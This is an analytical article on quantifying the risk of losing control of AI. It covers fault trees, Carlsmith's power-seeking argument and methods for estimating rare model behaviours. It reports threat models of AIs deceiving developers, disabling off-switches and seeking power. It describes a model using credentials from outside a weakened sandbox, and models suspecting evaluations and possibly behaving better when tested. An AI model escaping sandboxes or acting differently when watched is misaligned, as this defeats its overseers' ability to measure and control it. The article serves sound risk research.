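The central values give 12.4 per cent, but the published median is 12.8 per cent. The two differ because each input is a range. For example, the probability that sandboxing fails is at least 0.5, most likely 0.6 and at most 0.7. For four of the six threats, the range extends further above the most likely value than below it, which raises the result slightly.

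A Monte Carlo simulation then picked a random value for every input from its range, calculated the total, and repeated this 1,000 times. Half of the totals were above 12.8 per cent, and nine in ten were between 11.3 and 14.4 per cent.

The right side of the diagram shows six consequences, from infrastructure collapse to human extinction, with severity scores from 7 to 10 and further safeguards. From these the authors calculate an "expected severity" of 1.85 on a ten-point scale. Their abstract presents this as the severity to expect once people have lost control, and concludes that the safeguards work in most scenarios.

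The formula multiplies every score by the 12.8 per cent probability of losing control, so 1.85 does not measure how bad losing control would be. Dividing out that probability gives about 14, which exceeds the scale's maximum of 10 because the formula adds the scores of six consequences that may occur together. A policymaker who read 1.85 as a score out of 10 would conclude that losing control of an advanced AI would be fairly minor.

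### Where the inputs came from

The appendix names sources for every input, which makes the calculation unusually easy to check. The left side has 23 inputs, consisting of six threats and 17 safeguards, some of which are repeated. For 12 of these inputs, the authors note that there is "no direct quote" for a figure and that they inferred it.

The 0.6 for sandboxing comes partly from a role-playing game in which one person plays an AI and tries to persuade another, playing a guard, to release it. The people playing the AI have succeeded in many games but not all, so the authors inferred that sandboxing fails 50 to 70 per cent of the time. They also write that a median expert estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction "implies" about 18 per cent for power-seeking, but they do not show how.

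Other inputs use real figures that measure something else. Several come from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. For the threat that an AI disables its off-switch, the appendix credits Carlsmith with a figure of about 65 per cent for "shutdown resistance". Carlsmith gives 65 per cent as the probability of each of two other claims: that advanced planning systems will be possible by 2070, and that some of them will do more than $1 trillion of damage.

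The 0.45 for alignment techniques rests on three estimates: Carlsmith's 40 per cent that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones, the philosopher Toby Ord's one in ten for catastrophe from unaligned AI, and a survey median of 10 per cent for doom from misalignment. The last two are estimates of the probability of the final disaster, which the fault tree is itself meant to calculate, and none of the three is the failure rate of a safeguard.

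The study ends by reporting that its result, 12.8 per cent, agrees with estimates by Ord, Carlsmith, the survey group AI Impacts and the consultancy Gladstone AI. All four also supplied inputs, which weakens the comparison. Disagreement would have been more informative, because it would have shown that the structure of the diagram changes the answer.

Better sources would be hard to find, because no one has a record of how often international governance fails to stop a power-seeking AI. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) suggests borrowing data from phenomena that resemble AI. That would at least replace invented figures with measured ones, though someone would still have to argue that the resemblance is close enough.

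### Why the interval is so narrow

An interval of 11.3 to 14.4 per cent looks remarkably precise for an event nobody has seen, particularly as several inputs could be off by a third or more. The authors say it reflects the model's consistency. It actually comes from the way they sampled the inputs, as other calculations with the same appendix show:

| Assumption | Probability of losing control |
|---|---|
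| Every input at its central value | 12.4% |
| Published 90% interval, inputs sampled independently | 11.3% to 14.4% |
| 90% interval if all inputs rise and fall together | 6.4% to 23.5% |
| Every input at its low or high bound | 4.3% to 30.1% |
| Central values, but safeguards fail together as far as possible | 37.7% |

Only the published interval is the study's own result. The other rows are fresh arithmetic on its inputs.

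Each run of the simulation drew all 23 values independently, so high draws for some inputs tended to be roughly cancelled out by low draws for others. The chance of all 23 values landing in the upper half of their ranges in the same run was one in 2²³, or about one in 8.4 million. With 1,000 runs, the simulation had practically no chance of coming near the extremes.

This would be reasonable if the errors in the inputs were unrelated, as they might be for a pump and a fire door from different manufacturers. But the same people estimated all of these inputs, often from the same few sources. If they were too optimistic about monitoring, they were probably too optimistic about red teaming too, since both depend on how well an AI can hide what it is doing.

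Suppose instead that the errors are perfectly correlated, so that when one input is at the 95th percentile of its range, all of them are. The 90 per cent interval then runs from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent, more than five times as wide as with independent errors. The actual correlation is presumably between these two extremes.

Assuming independence is even harder to defend for safeguards that appear more than once in the tree. Alignment techniques guard against three threats, and the simulation drew a separate failure rate for each threat. In a single run, the same techniques could be fairly reliable against an AI that deceives its developers and unreliable against one whose values have become fixed. Some difference is plausible, but most of the uncertainty is about whether the techniques work at all.

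The study's own sensitivity analysis supports this. Moving the six threats to their low bounds together, with the safeguards unchanged, lowered the risk to 8.2 per cent. Moving the threats to their high bounds raised it to 17.9 per cent. Both figures are well outside the 90 per cent interval, although only six of the 23 inputs changed.

Analysts can sample inputs jointly with a copula, a function that sets how strongly several uncertain quantities move together without changing the range of any one of them. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* applies copulas to AI risk. Analysts would still have to choose how strong the connection is, but readers would see that choice, whereas they can easily overlook an assumption of independence.

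The last row of the table concerns a different kind of dependence. The safeguards might fail together, even if every failure rate were known exactly. Against an AI that improves itself, sandboxing fails with probability 0.6, limits on computing power with 0.4 and alignment techniques with 0.45. If these failures are independent, all three occur together with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.108.

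The safeguards cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so the probability of joint failure is at most 0.4. It reaches 0.4 if sandboxing and alignment techniques fail whenever the limits on computing power do. The risk from this threat then rises from 1.6 to 6 per cent. Making the same assumption for all six threats raises the overall risk to 37.7 per cent, three times the study's central estimate, without changing any stated probability.

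That is an upper limit on how well the safeguards could work rather than a forecast, and engineers have methods for estimating how far real safeguards fall short of it. The paper lists independence among its assumptions and warns that correlated failures could raise the risk, but its headline interval does not account for them.

The calculation also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, though this matters less. An AI that seeks power might well deceive its developers and also disable its off-switch. At their high bounds, the probabilities of the six threats add up to 1.28, which is impossible for mutually exclusive events. Treating the threats as independent would lower the central figure only from 12.4 to 11.8 per cent, and the highest from 30.1 to 26.6 per cent.

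### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith avoided the assumption of independence by making every probability conditional on the steps before it. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how power would help them. It has the shape of a fault tree with a single AND gate:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, if the earlier steps hold | Product so far |
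|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
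| 6. The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He published the estimate of about 5 per cent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later.

Multiplying conditional probabilities is exact, whether or not the steps are related. It also lets readers replace a number they disagree with. Someone who now considers the first two steps settled can multiply the remaining four to get 9.9 per cent.

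Carlsmith acknowledged that his numbers were unstable. Using low and high estimates at every step gave results from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also tried random sampling, as the bow-tie study later did, and warned in a footnote that it narrowed the range and missed some of the correlations.

Even with a full distribution, the choice of summary figure can change the answer considerably. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates combined many people's estimates for Carlsmith's steps into a large set of synthetic forecasts and reported a typical risk of about 1.6 per cent, using the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the few very high forecasts. The ordinary average of the same forecasts is about 9.7 per cent.

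The ordinary average is usually the right one for deciding whether to act. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent, catastrophe follows in 25 per cent of cases on average. The geometric mean of the odds gives only 9 per cent, so anyone who used it to set betting odds would lose money on average. Bates preferred the geometric mean only weakly and put more emphasis on the spread, which gave about a one-in-three chance that the risk is below 1 per cent.

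### Do long chains make the answer too low?

Multiplying six moderate probabilities gives a small one, and critics suspect that this explains much of Carlsmith's result. Yudkowsky had already raised this objection, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, to a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, which made Trump's overall chance about 2 per cent.

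By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets put it at 74 per cent. One surprising candidate does not prove that 2 per cent was wrong, since unlikely things happen, but it suggests that Silver had not considered what else would be true of a candidate who had already passed four stages.

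Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and there is an even chance that the institutions in charge are competent. Each safeguard fails with probability 0.2 if they are competent and 0.8 if they are not, and the failures are otherwise independent. An analyst who looks at each safeguard separately gets 0.5 for each and multiplies these to get 0.125 for all three. The correct probability is 0.26, about twice as high, because incompetence makes all three safeguards more likely to fail together.

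The first failure is evidence that the institutions are incompetent, so it raises the probability of the second to 0.68. After two failures, the probability of a third is 0.76. The correct probability of all three is therefore 0.26, about twice the figure from treating the failures as independent. Carlsmith acknowledged that people may not fully imagine what they would believe if the earlier steps came true.

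Yudkowsky also pointed out that people prefer moderate probabilities, especially if they have read about the dangers of overconfidence. Someone who never gives any step more than 80 per cent will give a ten-step disaster at most 11 per cent, whatever the disaster is. A sceptic can therefore lower the result by dividing the story into more steps.

Carlsmith tested for this by reducing his argument to three steps, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The test is weak, as he admitted, because he was used to thinking in six steps and deliberately kept his numbers consistent.

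### The same argument with the gate reversed

Nate Soares, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepted the three-step version and gave its steps probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he attributed much of the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's to disagreements about AI itself, such as how hard alignment is. But he also suspected that Carlsmith's choice of steps had lowered the estimate.

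Soares wrote a chain of conditions for survival, in which humanity needs all three of at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Someone trying to be modest might give these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares did not endorse these estimates. His point was that several moderate probabilities multiply to a low one, so they produce optimism when catastrophe needs many things to happen and pessimism when survival does.

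In a fault tree, this disagreement is about which gate sits directly beneath catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain uses an AND gate, while Soares's example uses an OR gate whose inputs are the absence of each requirement. Restating Carlsmith's chain in terms of survival does not resolve the disagreement, because the tree stays the same.

Carlsmith replied that humanity may not need to meet all three requirements. A flawed research community might still solve an easy problem, and some people might survive even if AI arrived within 20 years. If humanity had a 30 per cent chance of surviving without meeting all three, the risk in Soares's example would fall from 77.5 to 54 per cent.

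Carlsmith also denied that an author may choose the number of steps freely. The prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats them requires several unlikely events, and an analyst should multiply their probabilities. Where one factor drives several steps, Carlsmith suggests making that factor its own step. In the example of the three safeguards, an analyst would first estimate how likely the institutions are to be competent, then calculate the risk if they are and if they aren't.

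Another reviewer, Eli Lifland, argued in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the question should be whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, not merely whether it avoids one. Carlsmith's chain stops in 2070, so a world that is still in danger at the end of that year counts as a success.

### Routes the chain leaves out

A chain also gives too low a figure if the disaster can happen without one of its steps. Carlsmith agreed that his estimate was a lower bound for catastrophe from power-seeking AI. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. He added only a percentage point or two for such cases because he thought almost any such scenario would include most of his steps.

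Omitted routes alone can hardly explain why Carlsmith's estimate was 5 per cent and Soares's was 77 per cent. If they were the only reason, about 93 per cent of the risk in Soares's estimate would have to come from routes outside Carlsmith's chain. Soares named few such routes, and the two differ mostly in the probabilities they assign to the steps themselves.

In a more recent case, the omission matters more. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog gave a five-step estimate of extinction or disempowerment from misaligned AI:

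0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.026

The factors are the probabilities that people build superintelligence, ordinary training fails to align it, better methods also fail, no near miss leads to a shutdown, and the AI can defeat humanity. Harms, a researcher at the same institute as Soares, observed that this chain leaves out people who use an obedient AI to do something terrible. The blogger had separately estimated the probability of such misuse at 8 per cent, three times the result of the whole chain.

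The blogger defended the method, saying that each step was conditional on the others and that people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying enough. Harms replied that calling the steps conditional is not enough to avoid the error. The two alignment steps, for example, are linked. If ordinary training has failed to align a superintelligence, alignment is probably harder than expected, and the better methods are more likely to fail too. Raising their failure probability from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the total to 5.2 per cent.

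Yudkowsky had used Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) as an example of the fallacy, and Kaufman made a similar defence. He had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and left out other routes because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. In his reply, he asked for more examples of how well such estimates perform before anyone called them a fallacy. This is a fair request, since a few chosen cases cannot show which way the method usually errs.

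OR gates can lead to the opposite mistake. As *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains, someone who lists enough routes to a disaster and slightly overestimates each can make almost anything seem likely. Ten independent routes at 10 per cent each give a 65 per cent chance that at least one occurs, while adding them incorrectly gives 100 per cent. Halving each estimate to 5 per cent would reduce the 65 per cent to 40 per cent.

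The 2026 bow-tie diagram may contain both mistakes. It multiplies moderate failure rates within each threat, which may make the result too low, and adds up six overlapping threats, which may make it too high. The total of 12.8 per cent doesn't show whether these errors cancel out.

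## Where can the probability of a model's behaviour come from?

About half of the inputs on the left side of the 2026 bow-tie diagram were inferences, because nobody had measured the quantities. An engineer could have estimated a valve's failure probability by dividing past failures by past attempts, using the pooled records of many plants.

The event "the model takes a destructive action" has no failure record like a valve's. Copies of a model are more alike than any two valves, since they all run from the same file, but what they do depends on the prompt, the tools, the version and the setting. An agent that has answered a million questions about a database without deleting anything may still delete a lot of data when asked to free up disk space. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless rewording of a request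 could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

An analyst therefore has to define the event much more narrowly than for a valve: this version of the model, with these tools, doing this hospital group's work for a year. The probability then has to come from tests, extrapolation beyond the tests, or experts.

### What clean tests can prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance that n trials in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. Someone who has seen n clean trials can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/n:

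| Clean trials | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The 3/n figure is an upper limit, not an estimate. A model that never misbehaves and one that misbehaves once in ten million trials would both probably pass three million trials. An analyst who enters 3/n in a fault tree is therefore mostly recording how many trials were run. If the model fails one trial, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and reaching a limit of one in a million then requires about 4.7 million trials.

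Software engineers have met this problem before. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of ten billion hours before failing, which is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

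Extrapolating from the fall in failure rate during debugging did not help either. Butler and Finelli considered a program whose failure rate per input had dropped from 98 per cent after the first fix to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would require running the program for about 340,000 years.

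Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that someone who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failure should expect an even chance of another 1,000 hours without failure. To expect an even chance of a billion more, they would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. Strong prior confidence would shorten the wait, but it has to be justified, and a good record with earlier products justifies only limited confidence. For someone who starts with no opinion and sees n successes in n attempts, the probability that the next product succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose first ten models all proved safe should therefore give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe, assuming it resembles the others.

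AI agents are an easier case in one respect, because the probabilities that matter are often much higher than one in a billion. Event A in the hospital tree, a destructive error by the model, had a yearly probability of 2 per cent. Showing that the true figure is no higher takes about 150 years of the agent's normal work without an error, which 1,000 copies running in parallel could complete in two months. Littlewood and Strigini looked back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and noted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible for ordinary software too. Other doubts then mattered more, such as whether engineers could trust the test set-up and the method for telling right answers from wrong ones.

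That second doubt is more serious for a language model because, as Jackson and colleagues point out, such a model can fail in ways that hide the error. The 150 years of test work would also have to resemble the hospital group's real work, with its half-finished migrations and badly labelled folders. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another. The count of test years restarts with each new version of the model.

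### How aviation manages without the number

Regulators require catastrophic failures of a civil aircraft's systems to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but Littlewood and Strigini noted that this requirement excludes software faults. For software, regulators rely on development assurance levels. Software whose errors would have worse consequences gets a higher level, which requires the manufacturer to supply more evidence that its engineers specified, reviewed and tested the program properly. Analysts can include a software error in an aircraft's fault tree, but they do not give the error a failure rate.

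Other standards contain similar reservations. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes one that offers no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data, because the available methods did not produce results anyone could trust. IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

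Littlewood and Strigini disliked how aviation regulators approve software. In their paraphrase, which some readers called a caricature, regulators require a tiny failure probability, admit that nobody can prove it, and accept other, insufficient evidence. Good engineering practice presumably makes programs more reliable, but the industry has not collected the data to show by how much, so nobody can convert an assurance level into a failure rate.

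Some engineers whom Littlewood and Strigini respect want to stop asking for probabilities of design errors altogether, because they think the request wastes money and tempts people to deceive themselves. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty is there whether or not anyone states it. They would rather see a claim with a stated level of confidence, even if the confidence turns out to be low. For example, a regulator can decide whether "we are 70 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000" is good enough.

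The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is adapting the assurance approach to machine learning. Engineers can trace each part of an ordinary program back to a requirement, but a trained model has no parts that correspond to requirements. EASA's concept paper on machine learning therefore develops "learning assurance", which covers how a developer prepares the data and trains the model. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the agency then put formal guidance on trustworthy AI out for consultation and planned a second proposal for 2026.

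In a 2026 paper for a meeting of civil aviation authorities, EASA says a manufacturer must show that an AI system works safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. This involves robustness tests, controls on the quality and representativeness of the data, monitoring, and a clear link to the aviation safety assessment. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as saying that it will at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and that it will not let safety-related systems continue learning in service.

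Both restrictions make sense for a component whose failure rate is hard to establish. The first limits the damage that unexpected behaviour can do, and the second ensures that the model in the aircraft is the one engineers tested. Most of this evidence would be hard to produce for a general-purpose agent, which has little or no declared operational domain. But a hospital group could copy the first restriction today by setting the agent's permissions according to the damage an error would cause, without estimating the error's probability.

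### Extrapolating to behaviour that tests have not shown

Someone who wants to estimate the probability can try to learn more from each test request by sampling many answers to it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

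Collecting 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They made a deliberately unsafe version of each model by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They collected answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the unsafe version gives an answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth. The resulting estimates matched the brute-force results with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

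That gives a probability for one request, while a deployed model receives millions of different ones. The AI company Anthropic studied how to account for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers measured the "elicitation probability" of each query in a test set, which is the chance that one answer to the query shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny but not zero, and the largest ones grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

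The regularity is that the logarithm of the largest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of queries. In an invented example, suppose that the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. Ten times as many queries have halved the exponent, and the forecast assumes that this continues:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the riskiest | Source |
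|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻² | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹ | Forecast |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably see nothing wrong, but should expect one of the 100,000 queries in a deployment to produce the behaviour 10% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set. They justify this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers also use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records.

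In the main experiment, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all trying to extract instructions for making it. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 queries, made from only 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all test sizes the average error was larger, about a factor of 50, so a minority of forecasts must have missed badly. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety estimate, and the forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

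A second experiment is closer to what a fault tree for an AI agent needs. The researchers generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. When testing had not yet found instructions that made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 0.14 on average. The simpler method was not much worse, with an average error of 0.18. Jones and colleagues caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

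They also forecast what they call aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This is the quantity needed for a basic event such as "the model errs at least once this year". Forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. That would be unacceptable for a pump's failure rate, but the forecasts are useful here because people would otherwise guess.

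The main weakness is the assumption that test queries and real queries come from the same source. Jones and colleagues extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude and did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do once they learn what works. A hospital group can use their method to estimate how often the agent will err on a larger number of similar tasks, but not on a new kind of task.

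The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has worked on much rarer events in much smaller models. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random input would make a network with one, two or four layers predict one particular word or word fragment. They ran each network more than four billion times to find the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the network only about 65,000 times.

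Wu and Hilton compared two approaches. One was importance sampling again, this time on the inputs. It searches for inputs that trigger the output, samples more of them, and corrects the estimate for the oversampling. The other splits the activations from each run into two parts, assumes that the parts are independent, and recombines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion artificial ones. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in the activation method because it doesn't search for triggering inputs, and a search can fail completely if those inputs are hard to find.

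Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the search methods often failed to find a trigger for the rarest outputs and returned an estimate of zero. In a fault tree, a zero for a basic event removes every cut set that contains it, so the calculation could omit the most dangerous rare behaviours. The recombination method never returned zero, but its estimates were systematically too high, most of all for the rarest outputs.

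Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks one very rare event into a series of more likely steps. If an activation has a 10 per cent chance of getting through each step towards the output once it has completed the previous one, nine steps give a probability of one in a billion, which can be estimated without a billion runs. The method's estimates were less biased than those from recombination but more scattered, and sometimes far too low. Which method is best depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Someone auditing for catastrophes may prefer an estimator that is usually too high.

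A follow-up from the Alignment Research Center, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), estimates the expected output from the network's structure, without using samples. This is more efficient than sampling, but the result is for untrained networks with random weights. All this work also concerns outputs that a computer can recognise with certainty, such as a particular word, rather than events such as the model taking a destructive action.

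### Asking experts

Many branches of a fault tree concern people as much as models, such as how many criminals will try to use a model for an attack. We can't learn this by testing the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how SaferAI gets such numbers from experts, mostly for cyberattacks.

They first choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a method. They then split the yearly damage into factors:

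damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The probability that an attack succeeds is itself the product of the probabilities of success at each step. Experts first estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Suppose 20 groups each try 5 times a year, succeed 10 per cent of the time and do $10 million of damage per success. The baseline damage is then $100 million a year.

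Next, the experts see evidence about a model, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and estimate how each factor would change if attackers had a model that good. If attempts rose from 5 to 8 and the success rate from 10 to 15 per cent, the damage would rise to $240 million. The group used Cybench, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, in earlier work. Once experts have given estimates for several scores, analysts can use a new model's score to estimate its factors without consulting the experts again.

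The elicitation follows the IDEA protocol. Experts estimate privately, compare and discuss their answers, and then revise them privately, so that the most senior person doesn't set the number for everyone. For each factor they give a most likely value and a range. A Monte Carlo simulation combines the ranges into a distribution for the total damage. Few people understand both AI and, for example, ransomware gangs, so the researchers are also trying out language models as estimators, after checking their answers against those of human experts.

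This is a much better way to collect judgements than writing down one's own. Experts have to say what a benchmark score implies about real-world harm, and anyone can later compare a forecast of tenfold damage with actual losses. But the link from score to probability is still a judgement, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm from AI to check it against.

The method also works better for misuse than for a model acting on its own. People have committed cyberattacks for decades, so experts can estimate how much AI adds to an existing baseline. Murray and colleagues also hope to cover loss of control, but its baseline without AI is zero by definition, so experts would have to estimate the whole risk with no historical rate to start from.

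### From a test rate to a yearly figure

Developers publish rates of misbehaviour in tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports one from November 2026. Anthropic put its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

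It would be a mistake to enter 0.031 in a fault tree as the probability that the model does this in a year, or in a session. The figure is conditional on a situation that testers built to provoke the behaviour. A yearly figure needs two more quantities:

events per year = sessions per year × share of sessions with a comparable situation × rate in that situation

Suppose customers run ten million sessions a year and a comparable situation arises in one session in 100,000. There would be 100 such situations and 100 × 0.031 = 3.1 events. But "one in 100,000" is made up, and other assumptions are equally defensible:

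| Share of sessions with a comparable situation | Situations per year | Expected events | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 310 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 3.1 | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 | 0.031 | 3% |

The test result is the same in every row, but the number of events varies by a factor of 10,000. Replacing Mythos 5.2 with the much worse Mythos 5 would raise the middle row from 3.1 events to 39, a smaller change than a 20-fold error in the share of sessions would cause.

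This share is easier to measure than the behaviour itself. A developer can take a random sample of past sessions and count how many gave the model a chance to reach files or credentials that it should not use, whether or not it took the chance. If the true share is one in 100,000, a sample of a million sessions would contain about ten. It is difficult to decide which sessions are comparable to the test, because a real company's sandbox has different security gaps from the one that the testers weakened, and a model may exploit one gap but not another.

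None of these events is a catastrophe. A model that opens the wrong file usually does no damage, and in the hospital tree the permission check and the backups would also have to fail for a catastrophe to happen. The calculation gives the probability of one basic event, and that probability would be different for a customer with different tools.

### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a valve, a language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the text of the test can reveal that it is a test. For example, the instructions may be oddly convenient, or the company in the scenario may not exist. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which, according to Anthropic, makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How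 AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This matters for the numbers because a test rate is an average over runs in which the model suspected a test and runs in which it did not:

test rate = share suspicious × rate when suspicious + share unsuspicious × rate when unsuspicious

Suppose a model suspects a test in 95 per cent of runs, and the published rate of bad actions across all runs is 3.1 per cent. The rate in the remaining 5 per cent of runs could be anywhere from zero, if every bad action came from the suspicious runs, to 62 per cent (0.031 ÷ 0.05), if none did. If the model rarely suspects a test in real use, the middle row of the table above could therefore be anything from about zero to 62 events.

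A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make its behaviour better or worse. A model that has learnt to look good in evaluations would behave better in a test than outside it. One that takes its surroundings for a simulation might be more reckless because the damage would not seem real. Suspicion also doesn't prove that behaviour changes, since a model can note that a scenario looks artificial and then do what it would have done anyway.

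Testers can report the rate separately for runs with and without signs of suspicion, which requires no extra runs. But when nearly all runs show suspicion, the group without it is too small to give a tight limit on the rate. If 50 of 1,000 runs show no suspicion and the behaviour occurs in none of those 50, the rule of 3/n gives an upper limit of 6 per cent for that group, regardless of the results of the other 950. More realistic tests would help, as would checking the model's behaviour in actual use, although the model may still suspect a test there.

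### Reporting what nobody knows

An analyst may have a decent estimate for the permission check but very little evidence about the model. Writing 0.02 for both hides that difference. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes reporting two numbers instead: belief, which is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility, which is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it will not.

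Lohn explains belief and plausibility with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star, and the plausibility is 4/6, because at most four sides can have stars. If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, assuming that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 comes from your ignorance of the hidden sides, so you could shrink it by looking at another side but not by rolling the die more carefully.

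Two people can state the same probability while knowing very different amounts. Lohn writes each position as three shares that add up to 1: evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it, and ignorance. The positions (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.001, 0.003, 0.996) both correspond to a probability of 25 per cent, because a quarter of the evidence in each points to catastrophe, although the first person knows a lot and the second almost nothing.

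People can also give different probabilities while holding the same belief. In one study, a group of sceptics put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent and a concerned group put it at 25 per cent. Lohn shows that both groups could hold the same belief of 0.0005 and differ only in how much evidence they see against a catastrophe. Nobody asked the groups about this evidence, so it isn't known whether this explains the difference. Lohn suggests also asking experts how strong the evidence is for the outcome and how strong it is against it.

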